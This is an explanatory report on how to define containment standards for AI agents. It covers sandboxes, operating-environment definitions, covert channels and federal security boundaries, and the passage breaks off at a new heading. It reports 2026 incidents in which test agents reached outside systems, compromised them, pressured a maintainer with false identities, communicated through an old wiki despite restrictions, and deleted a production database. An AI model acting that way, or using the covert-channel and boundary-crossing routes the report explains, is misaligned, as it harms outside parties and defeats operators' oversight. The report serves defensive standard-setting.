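# Defining a containment standard for AI systems: operating environments, sandboxes and escapes

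## What a containment standard has to specify

A containment standard for AI systems specifies where a system must stay, what may cross that boundary, and which events count as a breach. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers have long confined programs they do not trust. Such a standard is harder to write for AI because the program that chooses an action often runs on a different machine from the programs that carry it out, and the system may do its ordinary work through services that other people also use. The system can also do something its operator never wanted without breaking through any barrier.

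### Basic vocabulary

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. It takes in text or other data and produces an output, such as a draft reply to an email. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and they are stored in files that anyone with access can copy.

An AI agent is a model joined to software, called a harness, that lets it take actions in pursuit of a goal, such as buying a train ticket rather than just suggesting a train. To take an action, the model writes a request in a set format, known as a tool call, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. If a user asks about tomorrow's weather, the model writes a tool call for a forecast, the harness queries a weather service, and the model uses the result to answer.

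A model and the commands it issues can run on different machines. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests agents with software called Inspect. Inspect and the model both run outside the restricted environment, and Inspect sends the model's commands into it to be executed.

Operators often run those commands in a container or a virtual machine. A container isolates a program and its files but still relies on the host computer's operating system; a web-hosting firm might keep each customer's shop in its own container on one server. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own operating system, as when someone runs Windows inside macOS. Egress is network traffic that leaves an environment, such as a photo uploaded from a phone. An allowlist names the destinations or actions the operator permits, and everything else fails, as on a child's tablet that opens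 only six approved websites.

### Two meanings of "sandbox"

In computer security, a sandbox is a restricted environment for running untrusted software. The glossary entry *Sandbox*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects several official definitions. One, from a March 2000 bulletin, uses the Java applet, a small program inside a web page, as its example. Another, for virtual machines, describes isolating each guest operating system from the others. All of them define a sandbox by what a program can reach.

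Lawyers also use "sandbox" to mean a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator lets a firm try out a new product for a limited time under supervision. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, traces these schemes to British rules for financial technology in 2016. The EU's AI Act obliges every member state to set up or join at least one for AI. Article 57 of the Act, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, calls for a "controlled environment" in which companies develop, train and test a system before it goes on the market. A company can use the paperwork from its time there to help show that it complies with the Act (*Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, The Regulatory Review, 2026).

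In that phrase, control means control by the regulator. The Act's definition allows testing in real-world conditions where appropriate, so a system could spend its whole time in a regulatory sandbox with no technical barrier around it.

The American proposal is even further from the engineer's meaning of "sandbox", because it would loosen the rules on companies rather than restrict what a program can do. Hendrix and Lennett (2025), in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*, describe a bill under which AI developers could ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal rules for two years, with renewals up to a total of ten. Companies would stay liable for harm under civil and criminal law.

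Containment concerns technical sandboxes rather than regulatory ones. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) make the same distinction from an engineering perspective in *AI Sandboxes*. They argue that a regulatory sandbox produces approvals, plans and reports, but cannot by itself provide technical validation.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several laboratories and a government institute reported that agents under test had acted on real systems outside the test, but they described similar events in different words. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet" and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says a model "reached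 the internet" and then gained "unauthorized access" to other organisations' systems, but describes OpenAI's models as having "broken out". UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they had no network barrier to defeat. It reported unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, counted roughly 30 disclosures of unauthorised actions by four laboratories between July and October, and thought the real number was probably above 80. Either figure is hard to interpret while the people reporting incidents have no common definition of one.

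### The five elements

A containment standard must specify what the operator has to contain, where the boundary is, which crossings are allowed, what counts as a breach, and what evidence shows compliance. Security teams already do something similar when they hire outsiders to attack their own systems. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, the contract for such a penetration test defines the targets and the excluded systems, specifies credentials, sets conditions for stopping, and covers how the tester keeps and destroys evidence.

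A hypothetical case shows why each element matters. A laboratory tests an agent's hacking skills in a virtual machine whose only exit is an internal service that downloads software libraries. (OpenAI's July test had a similar exit, according to aicentral's *Thinking Outside the Box*.) The laboratory's rule is "The agent must stay in its sandbox." Overnight, the agent finds a flaw in the download service, uses it to reach a public web server, and leaves a script there that keeps running after the test ends. Most people would think the laboratory had broken its rule, but its lawyer could deny this in several ways.

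A containment standard has to name what it covers: the weights, the running model, the harness, and whatever the agent starts or copies elsewhere. Otherwise, a lawyer could argue that a script the agent started elsewhere is not the agent, since the script contains no model and the model never moved. Copies are also important to cover. In October 2026, three US agencies published practices for incidents in AI training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the agencies flag two channels of particular concern, the copying of weights and the running of a model where nobody monitors it.

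The download service belongs to the laboratory and sits on its network, so the lawyer can say that the agent did not escape by breaking into it. Nobody can contradict this unless the laboratory declared a boundary beforehand. The laboratory could draw it around the virtual machine, the test network or the whole company, and the agent crossed each of these at a different moment, if it crossed them at all.

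The agent needs some network access to fetch libraries. If the rule doesn't list permitted destinations, the request to the web server looks like another download over access the laboratory itself allowed. The US agencies recommend a strict allowlist, with a monitored gateway for whatever access the task requires. Even a good list may leave a gap, because permission to use a tool does not cover every use of it. Eurasia Review gives the example of a research agent that may inspect a project's code but may not contact the person who maintains it.

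Even if the laboratory has settled all that, the lawyer can still argue that a breach needs a victim and that the owner of the web server lost nothing. A standard might count every unlisted crossing as a breach, or only the defeat of a technical control, or only actual harm. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting the production database and its backups. The chief executive blamed a blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user. A standard that counted only defeated technical controls would arguably miss this case, even though the company lost its data.

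Finally, the laboratory may have deleted its network logs after a week, or left them where the agent could edit them. The lawyer would then have little reliable evidence to rebut. Even a laboratory that searches willingly can miss incidents. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 test transcripts and reported three incidents in July, then found a fourth in August among transcripts that the scan had missed. Outsiders have less information. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, tried to score OpenAI's test environment layer by layer from the public account, but mostly could not because the account left out basic details such as which files the agents could read or write.

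The evidence also has to show that the boundary exists as the operator declared it. SC Media cites a separate test that the firm Irregular ran for OpenAI, in which the model's instructions ruled out internet access but the environment had it. The fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and the model exploited the real site, which even a faultless written scope would not have prevented.

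Singh and colleagues give a formal version of part of this list. They break a sandbox down into eight parts:

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).

Here U stands for the AI system under test, E for the model of its surroundings, B for the boundary, C for the range of inputs the experimenter can vary, M for the monitors, I for the means of intervening, A for the preserved evidence and R for the risk that remains. U, B and A match three of the five elements. The formula has no separate term for permissible crossings or for a breach. That suits Singh and colleagues, who want to know what a test result can prove, but someone enforcing a rule also has to know when an operator has broken it.

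### Who writes the rule, and what follows from a breach

The five answers can appear in a technical standard, voluntary guidance, a company's own policy or a statute. The consequences of ignoring them would differ, even if the wording were identical.

Experts draft technical standards through bodies such as NIST or the International Organization for Standardization, and aim for requirements that a third party can test. An operator that fails the test may lose a certificate or a customer, but it faces no fine unless a law or contract makes the standard binding. For AI agents, this work is at an early stage. In slides from May 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre described an agent-specific supplement to NIST's catalogue of security controls as still under way (NCCoE, 2026). That work was to draw on more than 500 responses to a request for information on agent security from the US Center for AI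 Standards and Innovation.

Guidance is advice, usually from a government agency or an industry group. The October practices, which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, are guidance. NIST calls them a "voluntary document", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. An operator that disregards the practices breaks no law, but the lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become the benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. The lawyers also expect the agencies' definitions to influence contracts and insurance questionnaires.

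A company writes its own policy and can change it at any time. After its incidents, Anthropic added real-time monitoring and hardened its sandboxes, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). Such changes may be very valuable, but outsiders usually can't hold the company to them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives an example of how a company can use this discretion. When OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Fischer and Presta add that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such events.

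Breaching a statute can bring an investigation, a court order or a fine, but a statute applies only to the events its definitions describe. Fischer and Presta judged in November 2026 that no AI breakout had clearly met the definition in the state reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois.

It is unclear whether EU law required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". The Act's definition of the term arguably leaves out the attack, though non-binding guidelines from the European Commission include cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported the attack anyway, and the EU's AI Office found the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

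## What is being contained, and what counts as its operating environment

To contain an AI agent, an operator has to know which parts make up the agent and where each one runs. The parts usually run on several machines, which may belong to different companies.

### The parts of an agent

A company might use a coding agent to fix bugs in its billing program. The weights are files in a vendor's data centre, where model servers load them and answer requests from many customers. The harness runs on one of the company's own servers. Tool processes, such as a command line or a text editor, run in a container on the same server. The agent has a memory of notes and logs that later sessions can read. It may start sub-agents, which each take on part of the job. It also has credentials, such as a repository token that lets it save changes to the company's code.

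A rule that covered only the model's weights would miss the harness, which determines what the model sees, which tools it may call and when the work stops. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single model call as the most limited kind of agent, one that gives an answer and takes no outside action. The harness also affects how capable the agent is. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), reports that mid-tier models in a capable harness can achieve results comparable to those of the strongest models in cybersecurity work.

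### Where the model runs and where it acts

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service for running agents that originally kept the harness, the session log and the sandbox in one container, so code written by the model ran in the same place as the credentials. Anthropic's engineers later moved the harness out. The harness now sends commands to the container and gets text back, and the same arrangement would work if the commands went to a phone or a Pokémon emulator.

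*SABER* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, takes this separation further by running each task's container with no network connection. The agent still works because the harness runs outside the container and makes the calls to the model provider.

When people say that "the AI left the sandbox", they are normally describing commands that started in the sandbox and reached or changed something outside it, while the model stayed on the same servers. The word "escape" can also be ambiguous. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that UK AISI said its agent had not directly escaped the test environment, even though it took unauthorised actions on the internet, which the institute had left open to it.

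Some designs put more of the agent inside the sandbox. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), the harness runs in the container and can reach only two other machines, one that runs the model and one that checks the agent's answers. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* describes running the harness inside the sandbox as convenient for prototypes, but warns that this puts the controlling software and the model's commands within the same boundary. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that many current agents have even less separation, with the model, the harness's core, the tools, the memory and the files all sharing one zone of trust.

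Copying weights is different because it puts the model on another machine. If an agent copied the weight files to a rented server and started the model there, switching off the original would not stop the copy. In the usual design, escaping the container is not enough to do this, because the weights are on a separate machine that the container may be unable to reach.

There is also a case in between. Anthropic points out that an attacker who took the credentials from its old single container could start new, unrestricted sessions and hand work to them. No weights would move, and the vendor would still be running the model, but the operator would not have set up the new agent and might not be watching it. A rule that covers only "the model leaving" would miss this case.

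### Four ways to define the operating environment

Research papers often define the environment vaguely. *OS Agents* (2025), a survey of agents that use computers and phones, defines it as the system or platform in which the agents operate. That is adequate for describing an agent, but it doesn't settle whether a server that the agent shares with the accounting department belongs to the environment. Security standards set more formal boundaries, such as the authorization boundary of US federal systems and the operational environment in the Common Criteria. An operator could define an agent's environment by location, reachability, authority or purpose.

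A definition by location lists the machines where the agent may run and act. It is the easiest definition to check, because an auditor can compare the list with the network logs. But an agent's ordinary work depends on machines that other people own and may replace without notice.

A definition by reachability covers everything the agent can contact, so it follows the risk more closely. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code an agent writes can access whatever files, credentials and network its environment has. Taken literally, though, this definition means an agent could never cross the boundary, because anything it reached would count as inside. The definition therefore has to use the reach the operator declared. If D is the set of things the operator says the agent may contact, and R is the set it can actually contact, then any contact outside D is a boundary crossing, and testers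 should look for whatever is in R but not in D.

To determine what an agent can reach, the operator also has to check where each connection starts. OpenAI's guidance says that some tool connections start from the customer's environment and others from OpenAI's own service. An allowlist around the customer's container would not block the connections that start at OpenAI, even though the agent requested them.

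Under a definition by authority, the environment is everything the agent's credentials permit. The Mitiga co-founder who wrote in TechRadar favours controls at this level, arguing that a deployed agent acts through its accounts and tokens, and that the records of their use are evidence the agent does not write itself. But credentials often permit more than anyone intended, as with the blanket deletion rights at PocketOS. The definition must also be limited to credentials that the operator issued for the task. Otherwise, an agent that found a colleague's password in a file would enlarge its own environment by using it.

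Finally, a definition by purpose covers the conditions for which someone designed the agent.

### Purpose: self-driving cars and the AI Act

Car engineers have for years used a purpose-based definition of an operating environment, called the operational design domain (ODD). SAE J3016, a standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) notes that these conditions can include limits on place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road features. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle designed to operate in one geographical area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. *OpenODD Concept Paper 2*, from the standards body ASAM, describes the ODD as the "operating environment" in which a vehicle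 can drive safely.

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) distinguishes the domain a vehicle operates in from the part of it that engineers designed the vehicle for. The same distinction is useful for agents, which can usually reach more than they need. Guidance from the University of York requires the vehicle to operate safely within the defined conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human driver.

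*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes an operational design domain (ODD) for AI systems in general, with entries for the application and its users. It says that nobody had extended the idea beyond vehicles. The car industry's experience suggests that this would be hard. *Setting AI in context* (2022), an interview study at an automotive supplier, found that the industry had no standard way of defining the context and that some assumptions had never been written down. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that engineers also can't list every situation in advance.

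I see two further problems in applying the idea to agents, though the second is more serious than the first.

Under the international standard summarised in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, a car with the highest level of automation has an unlimited operational design domain (ODD), because it can operate everywhere. Similarly, if a vendor sells an agent for "any task on a computer", nothing on a computer is outside its purpose. The more serious problem is that an agent can leave its operating environment through its own actions, whereas a car mostly leaves its ODD because conditions change around it, as when fog comes down. An agent can also change the conditions itself, for example by opening a new network connection.

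The EU AI Act has a legal counterpart in "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as set out in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* page has the same wording.

In its *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), the law firm White & Case complains that the related term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which relies on an intended purpose, leaves unclear whose intention counts and whether anyone has to state it in advance. The definition of intended purpose seems to answer part of this, since it names the provider and refers to documents, but it may not help much with agents. If the vendor is the provider and advertises its agent for "software development", the intended purpose is much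 broader than the company's goal of fixing its billing bugs.

### One coding agent under all four definitions

The company's coding agent runs in a container with no general internet access, but it can contact the service that stores the company's code and a package mirror, an internal server that keeps copies of public software libraries for every team. The repository token gives access to all the company's repositories, although the task concerns only the billing program. When the agent saves a change, a build server fetches the new code and runs its tests. For the definition by location, suppose the company lists only the container and the server that hosts both it and the harness.

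| Component | Location | Reachability | Authority | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Company server running the harness | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Vendor's model server | Outside | Inside | Inside, for model requests | Inside, for model requests |
| Package mirror | Outside | Inside | Unclear, as it asks for no credential | Inside, for downloading libraries |
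| Billing repository | Outside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Other repositories | Outside | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Build server | Outside | Outside, unless indirect contact counts | Outside, as the token gives no login there | Inside, for testing the agent's changes |

Location gives the strangest result, because it leaves the model outside its own agent's operating environment. The company could add the vendor's machines to the list, but it probably doesn't know which ones they are. Reachability and authority both include the other repositories, which the agent has no reason to touch. A narrower token would exclude them. Purpose gives the most sensible answers, but three of them depend on what the agent is doing with the component, which a firewall often cannot detect.

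The build server is the most difficult case in the table. Suppose the agent writes a test that sends a request to a public website. The container cannot reach the site, but an hour later the build server, which has internet access, runs the test and sends the request.

Under the location definition, the agent's code ran on an unlisted machine, but so does every other change it saves, so each one would trigger an alarm. Under the reachability definition, the agent contacted nothing forbidden. The company could also count indirect contact, but the mirror fetches its libraries from the internet, so much of the internet would then be inside the operating environment. The agent also did nothing wrong under the authority definition, because the token allowed it to save the code and the build server used its own permissions to send the request. Under the purpose definition, the answer depends on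 whether a billing test needed to contact that website, which somebody has to judge.

A practical rule would probably need both a technical boundary and a statement of purpose. The US agencies moved in this direction in their October practices, which, according to The Vanguard USA, ask operators to define the intended security boundaries and scope of actions for each agent.

### SideKernel's two boundaries

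*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) is one attempt to make the technical line explicit. It describes a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers. The agent, including its harness, runs in a small virtual machine, while the model stays with the vendor. Prasakis treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside that machine, whatever the reason for its behaviour, and draws two boundaries around it.

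The north boundary covers all communication with machines other than the user's computer (the host), including others on the same local network. It protects the user's data from theft and protects outsiders from attack by the agent. The south boundary covers communication between the sandbox and the host. It protects the host from malware and the loss of files. Every connection out of the sandbox crosses one of these two boundaries, which makes the definition easy to apply.

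Both boundaries have deliberate openings. A switch can block all traffic to the north except the connection to the vendor's model, which the agent needs to work. To the south, the agent can read, edit or destroy anything in the folder from which the user started it. Any network port the agent opens automatically becomes available on the host, and Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could use this to expose a harmful service. He accepts these risks for convenience. The model's login details are better protected. A small program on the host adds them to outgoing requests, so they do not stay inside the sandbox.

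For the billing agent, the scheme would put the package mirror and a stranger's web server on the same side, the north. It cannot yet allow one and block the other, and it does not record which outside addresses the agent contacts. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a slightly richer scheme that the institute's testers use. It classifies isolation by host and network, which roughly match Prasakis's south and north, and by tooling, meaning limits on which tools the model may use.

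Many users have no such line. In Prasakis's informal survey, 35 of 68 people who used coding agents had never run one in a sandbox. For them, the environment defined by location is presumably the whole computer.

### Hard cases

Even when agents run in separate containers, shared services make it harder to define each agent's environment. In *AgBench* (2026), a test of agents for personal devices, each task has its own container, but tasks running at the same time share processors, memory, storage and a local model service. Sharing hardware can't by itself put one agent inside another's environment, because then every customer of a large data centre would be inside every other customer's environment. It makes more sense to decide which operations on a shared service fall within an agent's environment. The billing agent, for example, may download a library from the mirror but may not change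 the mirror's settings.

Information can also come in through such services. UK AISI found that an agent could work out who was operating its sandbox, which cloud provider hosted it and how some internal systems worked. This might not count as a crossing under a rule that covered only outgoing connections.

An AI system may run in an environment that belongs to its developer, a customer or a contractor. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four vendors and finds that OpenAI offers its own sandbox, while Anthropic leaves customers to supply one for its computer-use tool. Other firms rent sandboxes out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one such service, E2B, which receives an agent's code over the web, runs it in a small virtual machine and returns the output. When several parties are involved, each may assume that another has cut off network access. TechRadar reports that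 in Anthropic's incidents, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the internet, while the models were told they were in an offline simulation.

The US government's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (CISA, 2021) apply to systems that an agency uses or operates, and to those that a contractor or another organisation operates on its behalf. A containment standard could likewise include systems run on an operator's behalf in the operating environment, so that the operator would remain responsible for them when it hires a contractor.

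Messages between agents can connect two environments that look safe separately. Suppose one agent can read the public web but has no credentials, and another holds the repository token but has no web access. If the second reads notes that the first writes, a stranger's web page can influence the company's code. Blocking the obvious channel may not be enough. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* reports that OpenAI agents used an old wiki website to communicate despite restrictions on communicating. Sub-agents need the same attention. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator withdraws its authority to redirect shipments. The main interface confirms the order, but a sub-agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service.

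A boundary that applied only while an agent was running would miss the effects of files that do nothing until someone opens or runs them elsewhere. TechRadar reports that a security vendor and 14 other systems installed a malicious software package during the 2026 incidents. An agent that publishes such a package never has to contact the machines that later run it. OpenAI advises reviewing files before moving them out of a sandbox. Such a boundary would also miss code that someone could plant to reopen access later, which the US agencies want operators to restrict, according to National Law Review.

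People may be the hardest case, because they have authority that the agent lacks. In UK AISI's July tests, Eurasia Review reports, an agent used false identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, but if they had agreed, the code would have entered the project through a legitimate account, without the agent defeating any technical control. The US agencies recognise the problem and list unauthorised communication with outside parties as an example of a control incident.

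An agent could also widen its environment by persuading its user to allow it. In SideKernel, an agent can ask for files from outside its folder, and the user decides whether to approve the request. The user must also approve turning the network back on.

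## How security standards draw a boundary around software

Engineers began drawing boundaries around untrusted programs on shared mainframes in the early 1970s. Their ideas still underlie the federal standards, product certificates and vendor policies that a containment standard for AI would probably borrow from. Each approach also relies on assumptions that do not always hold for AI agents.

### Lampson's confinement problem

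*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Today, this could be a small business that enters its accounts into a stranger's tax calculator. Ordinary access controls can stop the calculator from opening the firm's other files, but they can't stop it from sending the accounts to the calculator's owner. The firm would probably never discover the leak, whereas a tax error would at least leave wrong figures as evidence.

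Lampson calls a program confined if it can pass information only to its caller. He lists ways a program could get round this. Some are obvious, such as saving a file in the program owner's directory or sending the owner a message. A less obvious way is to use the caller's bill. The owner has to receive a copy, so a program that does calculations on the caller's accounts and charges by usage could encode a few bits of those accounts in the amount.

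Other leaks use features that nobody designed for communication. Suppose the operating system refuses to let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The calculator can open a file to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0, and the owner's program reads the signal by trying to open the same file. Two more files serve as clocks, one to show that a bit is ready and one to show that the owner has received it. The calculator can then send a stream of data without writing anything. It could also vary its load on the machine, so that the owner's program can detect the changes in speed. Lampson notes that a suitable code would get the message through no matter how faint the effect, though perhaps very slowly.

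He calls this last kind of channel covert because nobody intended it to carry information. The bill is a legitimate channel, and files are storage channels.

Forbidding the program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson considers this impractical, since even reading a file involves the operating system. He instead lets a confined program call another program that is trusted or also confined, a rule he calls transitivity. The customer must determine what goes into the bill and the covert channels, much as a buyer fills in the price on a purchase order. The operating system then enforces the customer's choice, for example by slowing the program down.

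Transitivity suits AI agents well. It would cover sub-agents and the build server that ran the billing agent's test. The company would have to either confine the server too or have grounds to believe that the server won't help the agent get information out.

Lampson's other conditions are harder to meet. A confined program must remember nothing from one call to the next, which would rule out the notes that many agents rely on. If the operator also had to determine every search query before the agent sent it, the agent would have little left to do. Lampson was also concerned only with information getting out, so an agent that deletes its operator's database, as one did at PocketOS, could be fully confined by his definition.

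### Anderson's reference monitor

A year earlier, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a related problem for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson and his panel assumed an attacker who already had an account and could write programs.

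Anderson's report proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what it may do. The report presents the list as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. A clerk's row might contain "read" under the payroll file and nothing under the printer. The monitor must be tamper-proof, check every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

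Anderson uses GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer, to show how a real product could fail all three requirements. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, which acted for the user with most of the hardware's memory checks switched off. The operating system itself could not qualify as the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify, and several teams had broken into it, so it was not tamper-proof.

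The size limit matters because Anderson did not think such attack teams could prove a system secure. If a team found no flaws, the system could still be insecure.

The concept does not cover everything that security depends on. Anderson assumes that the computer identifies every user correctly, that guards and locks protect the equipment, that nobody can tamper with the communication lines, and that the hardware works. Somebody also has to write the list of permissions, and even a perfect monitor will enforce badly chosen ones, such as the blanket deletion rights at PocketOS.

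In an agent, the obvious place for a reference monitor is the harness or a layer beneath it, because the model's tool calls pass through there. Anderson's requirements then serve as practical tests of the design. A harness is not tamper-proof if the agent can edit its settings, and it does not check every access if it inspects each command but not what a script does while running.

The size requirement also excludes the model, because nobody can completely analyse a network with billions of weights. An instruction in the prompt and a second model that reviews the first one's actions both depend on such a network, so neither can be a reference monitor in Anderson's sense, though both may still prevent many unwanted actions.

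### The Orange Book's tolerance for covert channels

Lampson had suggested limiting the speed of covert channels as a less demanding option for customers who would accept some leakage. The US Department of Defense later gave figures for these rates in its criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book. The criteria first appeared in 1983 and became a department standard in 1985 (Gligor, 1993, *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*). For systems in the higher classes, developers had to look for covert channels and measure or estimate the maximum rate of each.

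The figures are in *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a short chapter of the Orange Book.

| Maximum rate of the channel | Treatment |
|---|---|
| More than 100 bits per second | "High"; a system holding classified data at several levels should have no such channel |
| 1 to 100 bits per second | Removal may be impractical; administrators should be able to audit its use |
| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings, with auditing wherever possible |
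| Less than 0.1 bits per second | Acceptable in most settings, with no call for auditing |

The upper figure was set at about the speed of many computer terminals of the time, 100 bits per second, because it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device normally displayed it. The 1-bit limit was chosen because slow channels were so deeply embedded in most designs that removing them could be very expensive and could make the computer slower for everyone.

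Gligor works through an example from Secure Xenix, a version of Unix. The system kept a table of files in use, which could fill up. A sender could fill the table or leave a space, and a receiver could tell which by trying to open a file. The maximum rate is roughly

B = b / (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs).

Ts is the average time to set the signal, Tr is the average time to read it and prepare for the next one, and Tcs is the time the computer takes to switch between the two programs. The encoding factor b is usually 1. Gligor's measurements give 12.1 milliseconds for Tr, 3.05 for Ts and 3 for Tcs. Each bit requires two switches, so it takes 21.15 milliseconds, and the channel carries about 47 bits per second. At that rate, the channel could stay in the system, but its use should be audited. Another channel, which used directories, carried only about 0.57 bits per second.

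Developers could also slow a channel down. One channel worked because the system numbered new processes in order, which let a receiver pick up a signal. Gligor reports that random numbering would make this channel negligible with almost no overhead. "Fuzzy time" makes the clocks that programs use to time each other less precise, and it slowed one system by 5 to 6 per cent.

The Orange Book is therefore a precedent for an AI standard that tolerates a measured amount of leakage. Its numbers would need rethinking, partly because the harm depends on what leaks. A limit that protects model weights well could be useless for passwords. At one bit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years to leak, while a 256-bit encryption key would take a little over four minutes.

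A limit in bits also gives little protection against harmful actions, because the command that deletes a database may be only a few dozen characters long.

### The authorization boundary in federal systems

US federal agencies draw a system's boundary according to who is responsible for what. NIST's glossary entry for *system boundary* defines the authorization boundary as all the components that an authorizing official is to approve for operation, excluding any connected system that has its own authorization. The authorizing official is a senior person who accepts, on the agency's behalf, the risk of running the system. The definition appears in SP 800-37, NIST's guide to managing risk, and SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. FedRAMP, the programme that assesses cloud services for government use, uses the same definition.

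The controls in SP 800-53 provide the technical barrier, which a list of approved components can't do by itself. SC-7 (boundary protection) requires the operator to monitor and control communications at the system's outer edge and at important points inside it. An optional addition to SC-7 blocks all traffic by default and allows only exceptions. AC-4 (information flow enforcement) requires the system to enforce approved rules about which information may move where, both within the system and between connected systems. SC-39 (process isolation) requires a separate execution domain for each running process, so that one process cannot interfere with another's memory.

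For AI agents, the most useful part of these standards may be the official who signs for the system. Someone might have noticed the open internet connection in Anthropic's incidents if one person had been required to sign for the whole set-up, including the evaluation partner's part.

Excluding connected systems causes more difficulty. When an agency's agent uses a vendor's model, the model probably runs in a system with its own authorization. The agent then spans two boundaries, each with its own responsible official, and its actions may affect a third party's computers outside both. The inventory can also go out of date quickly, since an agent with the right permissions can start a new server within minutes.

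SC-39 has a less visible gap. A company can run each of an agent's tools in a separate process, but all the results go into the model's context, the text it reads before choosing its next action. A web page fetched by one tool could therefore influence the next command the model gives another tool. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* reports that all four agents in its case study mixed trusted and untrusted data in this way. It suggests giving each tool call a fresh context with only the data that call needs, which would be closer to process isolation for ordinary programs.

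### Product certificates: Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Its boundary is the target of evaluation, which is the product or part of a product that the evaluators examine. The vendor usually supplies a document called the security target, which lists the threats the product should resist and the assumptions about its operational environment. Typical assumptions are that the administrators are trustworthy and that the machine is in a locked room. The evaluators do not test whether these are true at any particular customer's site, so a customer can rely on the certificate only to the extent that the site matches the security target.

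An AI laboratory could usefully copy the habit of writing down assumptions. If its test plan lists "the test network has no route to the internet" as an assumption, everyone knows somebody has to check it before the test begins.

A vendor can also define the target narrowly. It might submit its container software for evaluation but leave out the harness that holds the credentials, and a customer who saw only the certificate could easily miss the omission. Certificates for agents may also go out of date quickly, because each covers a particular version in a particular configuration, and AI vendors may change the model or the harness every few weeks. An agent can even make an assumption false by its own actions. For example, assuming that administrators are trustworthy offers little protection once the agent has found an administrator's password.

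FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and manage the keys. A module's cryptographic boundary is an explicit perimeter around all its hardware, software and firmware, and data and commands cross it only at defined interfaces. When the module is purely software, the operating system it depends on is outside the boundary.

The same design can protect an agent's credentials. A small, separate component holds the key and uses it on request but never reveals it, so the agent cannot copy the key to another machine. SideKernel similarly keeps the model's login details outside the sandbox.

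An agent can misuse a signing key without extracting it from the cryptographic module that holds it. If the module signs whatever the agent submits, the agent can obtain a valid signature on a malicious software update. A cryptographic module can have a narrow interface because it offers a few fixed services, whereas a command line accepts almost anything.

### Microsoft's published list

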